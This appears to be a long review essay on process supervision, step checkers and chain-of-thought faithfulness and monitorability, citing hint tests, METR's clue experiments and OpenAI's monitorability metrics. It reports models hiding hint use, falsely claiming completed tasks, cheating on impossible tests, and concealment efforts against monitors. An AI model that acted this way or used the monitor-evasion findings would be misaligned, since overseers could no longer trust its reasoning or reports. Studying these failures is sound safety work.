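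Training a checker only on whether solutions end correctly produces scores with the same meaning. According to a theorem in *AutoPSV* (2024), such a checker's ideal score for a partial solution is the probability that the solution will end correctly. *AutoPSV* therefore treats a large enough drop in the score from one step to the next as an error.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using the change in the score rather than the score itself also matters when the scores serve as rewards. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and the model that writes the continuations always begins with a familiar first step. It then succeeds 60% of the time, whatever it does next. An unfamiliar first step guarantees success if the right second step follows, but the model finds that second step only 10% of the time and otherwise fails.

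| Route | Sum of the chances of success | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with the right second step | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 |

If the reward is the sum of the chances of success after each step, training favours the familiar route, which works 60% of the time, over the unfamiliar one, which always works. Rewarding the change in that chance at each step favours the better route, because the changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds whichever model writes the continuations, provided the estimates are accurate. But the valid first step on the unfamiliar route still gets −0.5, so these scores can train a model to succeed without showing which steps are valid.

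### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One trained the model to imitate solutions written by people, which they count as process supervision. The other trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions with correct answers. In some versions, a trained checker chose among 96 attempts at each problem.

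| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | checker trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | checker trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | checker trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a checker trained on answers | the same checker | 12.7% | 3.4% |

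The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but imitation led to far fewer wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues' headline result is that reasoning errors among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and much larger model that only received example solutions in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from the last row of the table, where the checker had learned from final answers, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of switching from answer labels to step labels. The estimates are also noisy. The 3.4% would be 0% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters said so, and 6.8% if one rater were enough.

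The scores from the checker trained on answers matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the checker than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other areas, a system can get better results by behaving badly, for example by manipulating its users into giving it higher ratings.

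In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of checker on harder problems, using a version of GPT-4. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the checker trained on steps picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the checker trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, the checker trained on steps also beat the one trained on final answers, 72.9% to 63.8%.

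The two checkers were trained on different data, though. The step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier version of the checker had rated highly, because labelling obvious errors adds little information. The other checker was trained on about ten times as many solutions, picked at random, and some of its labels were misleading because the solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

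To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, with labels from the large step-trained checker instead of humans. Step labels gave better results than answer labels at every amount of data. Answer labels also worked better when they came from the large checker, which could mark down a correct answer reached by luck, than when they came from an answer key. This is good evidence that the location of an error helps a checker to learn. But every test in the paper counts right answers, so the results don't show how many of the chosen solutions had valid steps. They also did not use the checkers' scores to train the solver.

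"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the difference between its results and those of Uesato and colleagues to the number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues had human labels for 1,560 solutions, and a small amount of step labelling performs about as well as a large amount of answer checking.

### Do step labels contain more information?

Jia and colleagues approach the comparison mathematically. In their model, each of the *H* steps in a solution earns a hidden reward, and the solution's total reward is the sum. Process supervision reveals the reward for each step, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. They estimate the step rewards by finding the function that best fits the totals. With high probability, the error this causes in the estimated average reward of any new strategy is at most a constant times

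*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of solutions, |*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. *C* measures how well the data cover the new strategy. An algorithm designed for step rewards can use these estimates, so outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of *H*.

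The theorem makes several demands:

- The true reward function must be among those under consideration.
- The data must come from a fixed strategy, and the guarantee does not extend to a model that generates new data as it learns, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.
- The data must cover every step the new strategy might take. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy and the old one take the same step from the same position. If the old strategy never took a step that the new one needs, *C* is infinite.

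The last condition is very hard for a language model to meet, because the model's position is all the text so far. If a model becomes twice as likely to write each step of a particular argument, the ratio for the last step is 1,024 after ten steps and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that write one piece of text at a time, where covering each step amounts to covering each complete solution. The theorem therefore doesn't settle much about long chains of thought. This isn't an argument for step labels, because the standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on *C*.

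If the total reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the theorem covers only getting correct answers, not whether the steps are valid. It fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of training gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but fits less easily with Lightman and colleagues' finding that step labels were better for selecting correct answers. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps probably come from the algorithms in use, not from a lack of information in the answers.

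### Grading proofs and grading the grader

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. The grader lists the problems it finds, then gives the whole proof, rather than each step, a score *s′* of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Experts had scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the grader's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score.

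With this reward alone, the grader could earn full marks for giving 0 to a proof that an expert had also given 0, even if the error it reported was invented. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the errors in the first one's report were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's verdict, so that inventing an error could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the first grader had been trained to satisfy the second, these ratings may somewhat overstate the improvement.

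The model that writes the proofs also grades its own work. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy and quality of its self-assessment).

A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

In the last two rounds of training, the graders replaced human labellers. The first grader examined each new proof several times, and the second checked every report of a problem. A proof got a low score if the second grader upheld enough reports, and full marks if it upheld none. Shao and colleagues discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

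For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are stronger evidence than a high score from the grader because experts did the marking. They also show that a checker can be useful without an answer key or a reference proof.

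### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a step checker without any step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a model read a solution, think about it in writing, label each step, and then judge whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on the final judgement. The training algorithm reinforces all the text that led to a reward, so careful checking that helped the model judge correctly also becomes more likely.

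The method was tested on ProcessBench, where a checker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones.

| Checker | Source of labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B version | sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| SCAN, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | sampled continuations | 61.7 |
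| UniversalPRM-7B | a stronger model | 74.3 |
| AutoPSV, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | answers only | 28.6 |
| TIPS, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | answers only | 77.7 |
| TIPS, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | answers only | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted to check | none | 87.9 |

TIPS reached 85.2 with only 3,200 labelled solutions. The published checkers started from different models, so the table doesn't show that human labels are worse than answers. TIPS clearly led the three methods that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which are the fairest to compare.

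Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. The information that the written thought contains about the steps is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before thinking) − (uncertainty due to wrong judgements) − (uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step's validity were known).

If both outcomes initially seem equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. A 10% error rate makes the second about 0.47 bits, and if the third is 0.1, the thought must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. This is a weak guarantee, because a thought could meet it by revealing only that some step was wrong. The evidence that the model can find the error comes from the benchmark. The formula helps explain when the method should fail, such as when the validity of the steps is only weakly related to the outcome. On tasks for AI agents, where that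 relationship is weaker, the three Qwen3 models improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and one got worse on one of the four tests.

### When every equation is true

A solution can also fail without containing a false equation. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, found that 67.1% of LLaMA-2-7B-chat's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems contained only true equations. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the problem calls for multiplying 16 by 3, and the answer should be $18. A program that checks only arithmetic would miss this error, but a person checking whether each step followed from the question would catch it in the first line.

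Hegde's test treats the solution as a small program and runs it on a changed question. If the price rises to $5, the model's method gives 5 × 41 = 205. When Hegde asked the model the new question, it answered 450 instead, so the test counts against the solution. The test needs no answer key and no second model to judge the result. It checks whether the model follows the method it wrote down, not whether the method is right.

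The test could be run on 847 of the 1,319 questions. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions to those questions. But the test rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions.

Using the checker to decide when the model should try again did not significantly improve accuracy. Suppose a second attempt repairs a share *R* of wrong solutions and spoils a share *D* of correct ones. Retrying helps only if more than *D*/(*R* + *D*) of the rejected solutions are wrong. If a retry repaired 12% and spoiled 24%, two thirds of the rejected solutions would have to be wrong to break even. Hegde's model repaired only 12.3% of its wrong solutions, so even a perfect checker would have led to only an estimated 66 corrected answers with the same number of retries. LLaMA-2 is old and weak, and current models are probably much better at repairing their work.

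### A hundred chances to reject a correct argument

Even a very accurate step checker can reject most long arguments. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, and its errors are independent. A correct argument with 100 steps has to pass 100 checks, so it survives with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366,

or about 37%. A ten-step argument survives 90% of the time. For 95% of correct 100-step arguments to survive, the checker could reject no more than about one good step in 1,950.

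Rejecting some correct arguments doesn't make the ones that pass less trustworthy. Suppose the checker accepts a good step 99% of the time and a bad step 5% of the time. An argument with 99 good steps and one bad one passes with probability 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.05, or about 1.8%. A correct argument is still about 20 times as likely to pass, so the main drawback is losing correct work.

The same effect arises when a checker reads one proof many times. If the checker wrongly finds fault with a correct proof in 1% of its readings, and it reads the proof 64 times independently, the proof will pass all 64 readings only 53% of the time.

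A system can avoid much of this loss by checking each step as the model writes it and asking for a new step whenever the checker rejects one. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can turn a weak solver into a strong one. For example, a model that writes a correct next step only 30% of the time would almost never complete 100 correct steps unaided. With a perfect checker and up to 20 tries at each step, it would fail at a given step with probability 0.7²⁰, about 0.08%, and have a 92% chance of completing all 100. Their theorem also covers learned checkers that make mistakes, in which case the share of wrong arguments depends on how often the checker accepts a bad step. The theorem assumes that an ideal checker belongs to a known class and that the learner gets expert feedback on where each argument first goes wrong.

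As with the checker that recognises only trial division, asking again won't help if the checker always rejects the same good step.

Multiplying scores also puts long solutions at a disadvantage. One hundred steps with a score of 0.99 each give a product of 0.37, but ten steps with a score of 0.95 each give 0.60, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. If the writer of the longer solution put two steps on each line and every line still scored 0.99, the product would rise to 0.61 and that solution would rank first, with the same reasoning.

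### Do step checks prescribe?

Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't be biased towards one path and reject valid but unfamiliar steps. Uesato and colleagues showed their labellers a reference solution, but asked them to identify only steps that were false or that the solver would have to undo.

Lightman and colleagues' standard still involved some judgement about method. A step avoided a negative label only if it was correct, appropriate and reasonable, and contained only calculations that a reader could easily verify. A solver using any method can meet the last requirement by writing more lines. Requiring steps to be reasonable leaves more room for bias, because a labeller who expects trial division might see no reason for the line 93² = 8,649, even though it is true.

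Some checkers are more likely to penalise unfamiliar steps because of how they work. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, had a language model work out what a step was trying to achieve, do that part again without seeing the original, and compare the results. The new version could support the original, contradict it, or be "not directly related". Miao and colleagues knew that a valid alternative could fall into the last group, so they gave it a smaller penalty:

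confidence = 2 / (1 + e^(*a* + 0.3*b*)),

where *a* is the number of contradicted steps and *b* the number of unrelated ones. One unrelated step leaves a confidence of 0.85, and one contradicted step leaves 0.54. But ten unrelated steps reduce it to 0.09. A solution that took a valid but unusual route throughout could therefore rank far below one with a real mistake.

Balcan and colleagues show that a set of correct arguments can replace the human expert in training the checker, provided the set contains every correct argument for each problem. If the set omitted a correct argument, the checker would learn to reject that argument.

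Abandoned attempts cause a different kind of false rejection. A reasoning model often tries an idea, finds that it fails, and starts again. A checker that stops at the first wrong step will reject the whole chain of thought, even if the model later corrected the error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) deal with this by first having another model, DeepSeek-V3, summarise the chain of thought. The summary keeps only the steps that lead to the answer, and the checker looks for the first error in those steps.

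Wu and colleagues trained their checker on more than 40,000 expert-labelled solutions, concentrating on those where its verdict changed when it checked the same solution again. On their own benchmark it scored an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contained an error, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. On ProcessBench it did about as well as the large general models. It also estimated that 7.0% of the solutions in a widely used training set had the right answer but faulty reasoning, close to the experts' assessment. When the checker helped choose among a model's attempts at the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 73.3% as the computing budget grew.

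This method lets a model explore without losing marks, but the checker judges only the summary. If DeepSeek-V3 silently repaired a mistake, the checker would accept reasoning that the original model never wrote. The checker might also reject a sound argument if the summary left out a necessary step.

Most required formats affect only the layout. Shao and colleagues' grader, for instance, got no reward unless it introduced its report with a fixed sentence and put its score in a box. Hegde's test restricts more than layout, because its program can only read a solution written as a chain of numerical equations. The program could not test an argument that counted the eggs in words or solved the problem with a diagram, even if a person would find the argument clear.

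## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

Checking every step of a model's written reasoning doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. For example, a model could copy the factorization 89 × 97 from a note in its prompt and then write out a flawless argument by Fermat's method, and a step checker would accept every line.

### Valid reasoning and faithful reasoning

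Valid steps support the conclusion, and faithful ones reflect the computation that produced the answer. Written reasoning can have either property without the other, as these four responses to the factoring problem show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The model calculates 93² − 8,633 = 16 = 4² and gets 89 × 97 from it. | The model copies 89 × 97 from its prompt, then writes the same calculation. |
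| **Invalid** | The model miscalculates 93² as 8,658, finds a difference of 25 = 5², and answers 88 × 98. | The model copies 89 × 97, then writes that these must be the factors because 9 × 7 ends in 3, as 8,633 does. |

The valid but unfaithful argument still proves that 89 and 97 are factors, but it is poor evidence of how the model will do on the next problem. If the model used Fermat's method, it should quickly factor 9,991, which is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103. If it copied the first answer from a note, it may fail when the prompt doesn't contain one.

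The difference matters more when a model makes decisions about people. Suppose a model screens job applications and rejects one because the applicant lacks a required licence. The reason is true and justifies the rejection. But if the model was responding to the applicant's age, it may also reject another older applicant who has the licence, and give some other reason. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without hiding anything sinister. For example, Claude has added two numbers one way and then described a different one, the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

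### Planting a hint

Nobody can yet trace the whole computation behind an answer, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. In a hint test, they ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023, on models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt asked them to. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two of the features that Turpin's team planted in the prompts. In one, the positions of the right answers to the example questions followed a pattern. In the other, the prompt attributed an answer to an authority figure. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them.

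Turpin and colleagues compared similar cases in which the planted feature changed the answer and none of the chains of thought mentioned it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain of thought determines the answer. Something other than the stated reasoning must have affected the answer.

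Models trained to reason at length might have been more open. Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from the user or an expert
- an answer the model had supposedly given earlier
- a visual pattern that marked the right options
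- an answer in the question's metadata
- code from the program that would grade the answer
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, some of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Developer and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Across the models, the rate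 was lowest for hints about an earlier answer (35.5%) and for opinions (53.9%).

A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks models recognise the hint and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the working. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements in the chain of thought.

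Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In one comparison, the classifiers' agreement on hints based on opinions was barely better than chance. This uncertainty is too small to explain a range from 40% to 90%, but it could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

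### When silence is not unfaithful

A model can give the hinted answer without having used the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examined this problem in an earlier Anthropic test, where the hint gave the correct answer to a question the model had first got wrong. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong at the first attempt and 16 of those right at the second. If the second prompt had contained a hint that the model didn't mention, the researchers would have counted these 16 answers as influenced by the hint and the reasoning as unfaithful. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing among all the options, but as METR points out, a model that has already ruled out two options will guess right more often than this correction assumes.

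A network carries out a huge number of operations in parallel, and any explanation in words has to omit most of them. The written reasoning may therefore leave out the hint even when it influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests may be measuring this incompleteness. It warns that developers who optimise for these tests could get models that mention hints without reporting what decided the answer.

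This objection is fair as a point about measurement, but it does little to help someone who wants to know about the omitted factor. An explanation of a hiring decision can leave out a lot and still be useful, but not if it leaves out the applicant's age when age decided the outcome.

### Cutting and changing steps

Researchers can also test faithfulness by altering the chain of thought itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the chain's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task, so faithfulness does not seem to be a fixed property of a model.

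Nwadike and colleagues turn this into a general test. If a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. In the factoring example, a researcher could replace "93² = 8,649" with "93² = 8,658" and let the model continue. If the model ends with 88 × 98, it was using that line.

If the model still gives the answer to 89 × 97, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have already had the answer without using the text, or it may have detected the error and recalculated. Only in the first case would the original line be unfaithful. Cutting the chain short is similarly ambiguous, because a model may finish the calculation halfway through and use the remaining text to check it.

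The two kinds of test also look for different failures. Suppose a hint leads the model to try Fermat's method, and the model then uses every line of its written reasoning to reach the answer. Altering a line will change the answer, so the chain passes the editing test, but it fails the hint test because it never mentions the hint. Nwadike and colleagues make the related point that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the model does not mention it.

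### METR's reply: make the hint hard to use

The hints in the original tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR argues that the tests are therefore a poor guide to dangerous behaviour such as planning sabotage, which probably takes enough steps that a model would need to work through them in its chain of thought. In practice, METR cares whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if it leaves some things out.

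METR tested Claude and Qwen models on difficult mathematics problems, with clues to the answers in the prompts. The answers were whole numbers that are hard to guess, and METR kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle was a programmer's note that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

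To find out whether a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, METR showed it the clue alone and told it to answer immediately. If the model gave the right answer at most 1% of the time, METR counted the chain of thought as necessary. Every model could immediately get the answer from the three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's test.

METR used a strict standard of faithfulness, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which required only that it show every major step in working the clue out. A model that claimed to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 would fail the strict standard but pass the relaxed one, because it shows the calculation.

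Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 responses for which the chain of thought was necessary, and it was not certain of those three.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Its detection rate was about 99% even for the simplest clues, because a model that jumps to the answer of a very hard problem leaves a suspicious gap in its reasoning. Specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide their use of the clues, but never fooled the detector on complex clues. Instructions to reason like a caveman or shout "Eureka!" made the chains of thought look even odder.

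These rates would not be good enough for every purpose. If 10 of 10,000 responses misused a clue, a detector this accurate would flag all 10, along with about 380 that didn't. The test was also easier than real monitoring because the responses with clues were to problems the model couldn't solve, and those without clues were to problems it could. o3 may therefore have picked up on differences unrelated to the clue. METR also tried to elicit concealment only through prompts, not training.

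The central finding has some independent support. Dhoot replicated a similar Google DeepMind experiment on 11 models from six families. The models unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but complex hints at close to that rate. METR accepts that simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may not show up in a chain of thought at all.

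### Measuring monitorability

METR's detector measures monitorability, which is weaker than faithfulness but often more useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that reads only English will get nothing from a chain of thought in French, even a perfectly faithful one.

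Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, needed cases in which they already knew the truth. They built three types of test:

- **Intervention tests** add something to the prompt, such as a patient's own diagnosis, and measure how much the model's answers change. The monitor has to detect the influence.
- **Process tests** use problems that experts believe have only a few possible solution methods. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those methods in its reasoning.
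- **Outcome-property tests** look at something the result gives away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

Process tests depend on experts having listed every method. For example, a physics problem about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, has three listed solutions, including one that uses the Lorentz factor. If a model found a fourth and explained it clearly, it would still count as unmonitorable. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a future model might invent new theorems. The error doesn't affect the model if researchers use the score only for measurement, but a developer who rewarded high scores would push the model toward the methods experts already know.

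The basic score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor with both rates at 99% scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its TNR is 0.

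Unlike precision (the share of alarms that are correct), the score does not depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does. Someone deciding whether to act on an alarm still needs to know the precision.

Intervention tests need a different calculation, because researchers cannot tell which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options. Without a hint, the model picks a particular option 25% of the time. With a hint pointing to that option, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the option in 80% + 5% = 85% of its responses. The experiment reveals the 25% and the 85% but not the 80%. From these, the share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least

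*R* = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71.

The true share is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 0.94. A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers, and proportionally less below that. If it flags 60%, its sensitivity is 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85. To get the final score, Guan and colleagues multiply this by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for responses without the hint and one for responses that received the hint but chose another option. If these are 98% and 90%, the score is

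0.85 × √(0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.80.

This standard is lenient because a monitor could miss almost a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get a perfect score. It stops being lenient if the model never gives the hinted answer without a hint, which is why METR's hard-to-guess problems are useful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that in general nobody can settle the counterfactual question of whether a particular answer would have been different without the hint.

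### What helps a monitor

OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost all of them, a monitor did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. The chain of thought alone also worked substantially better than the actions and answers alone. Showing the monitor everything usually worked best, although in a few training runs the agent's final response contained text that misled the monitor.

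Some properties remained hard to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability scores on a test of whether models side with a user who describes a personal dispute. In another environment, tools failed and models falsely claimed to have completed the task. Some of their chains of thought showed no trace of the lie, probably because telling it takes no planning. This fits METR's view that simple behaviour is the hardest to monitor.

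Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A user can sometimes make a single answer easier to monitor afterwards by asking the model whether it used the hint or did anything "sketchy". Giving the monitor the chain of thought from this follow-up improved its predictions, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Giving it only the follow-up answer helped less, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their answers to the user.

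Guan and colleagues also measured monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, except for a noticeable fall midway through the second. These changes largely followed the length of the chains of thought. Two runs at one company are limited evidence, and training that puts pressure on the chain of thought can make it much less informative.

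To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to a hundred times more computing for the initial training of some than of others. A larger model can do more work inside the network for each piece of text it writes, so it may write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI found that, in general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needed more computing to do this and was still slightly less capable. The pattern is tentative because OpenAI trained each size only once and the middle-sized model did not fit the trend well.

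All the monitors in these experiments were OpenAI models, so the chains of thought of other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to read. The comparison with other developers is also incomplete, because Guan and colleagues left out Claude 4 models and recent Gemini models, whose reasoning outsiders could see only in summary. Another model writes these summaries and may omit details a monitor needs.

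### What a causal account would need

Researchers still can't fully explain how a chain of thought affects the answer. A full explanation would have to separate two ways that something in the prompt can influence the answer. It can affect the answer directly, in which case the model could have settled on its answer before writing the chain, which would then be a justification added afterwards. It can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning that the model writes and uses to reach its answer.

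A chain of thought can leave out computation that affected the answer. If that computation bypasses the text, the text may contain no trace of it, and an observer would have to look at the activations. If it happens while the model is writing, it may affect the choice of words and steps without the model describing it. Even a completely honest chain would be incomplete, because the network performs a large computation for every piece of text it produces. Showing that the model needs its chain of thought therefore rules out the possibility that the reasoning was made up afterwards, but it does not show that the chain mentions everything that mattered.

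Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this gap in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026). Their main model, Qwen3-8B, had to diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from a patient's laboratory results, history and personal details. They removed one detail at a time and generated up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a case. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first, so it could not have had the answer before it started to write.

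Using the same lower bound *R*, they found that the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and that an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid medicine) had influenced at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either as a reason, not counting times when it only repeated the patient's details at the start.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needed its chain for something else, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account separately at the end. They took chains that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and kept each one unchanged up to the point where the model's preferred diagnosis stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt and made the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence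 must therefore have come through the writing of the chain, even though the chain did not mention it.

Bürger and colleagues use these results to replace the simple division between necessary and unnecessary chains with four levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may be able to reach the answer without a chain of thought.
- **Level 1:** it needs the chain to reach the answer, but the factor of interest might act separately.
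- **Level 2:** the factor cannot act separately from the chain.
- **Level 3:** the model has to devote a run of consecutive steps mainly to that factor.

The patient's sex is at least at Level 2, where it can influence many small choices without any sentence being about it. METR's harder clues probably belong at Level 3, since a model that has to count the characters in a phrase and add 4,002 must spend several steps on the clue. This would explain why the model's use of the clue was visible in one experiment but the influence of the patient's sex was hidden in the other.

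The new results come only from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading systems have. The scoring also treats anything with a clear effect on the answer as important enough to mention. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become monitorable at Level 3 if the run of steps is long enough, but they have not tested this or measured which level would be required for behaviour such as sabotage. An agent that plans an attack over many steps may have to write down much of the plan, but a preference that slightly shifts each of its decisions might never appear in the text.

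## What happens when the chain of thought is itself rewarded?

When developers find that a model's chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, they can treat the plan as evidence about the model, or they can lower the model's reward for writing it. Lowering the reward may teach the model to stop cheating, but it may also teach the model to cheat without writing about it, which would leave the developers without that evidence.

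OpenAI has argued both for and against rewarding the chain of thought. In 2023, it said that process supervision encourages a model to follow a process people approve of, which should also make its reasoning easier to interpret, whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process. By 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI restated an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its leading models. Bowen Baker worked on both publications, but the purpose had changed. In 2023, the researchers wanted to remove mistakes from solutions to mathematics problems. Later they also wanted to use the chain of thought to learn what an AI agent intended to do, and it is less useful for that if the model has learned to write it for a grader.

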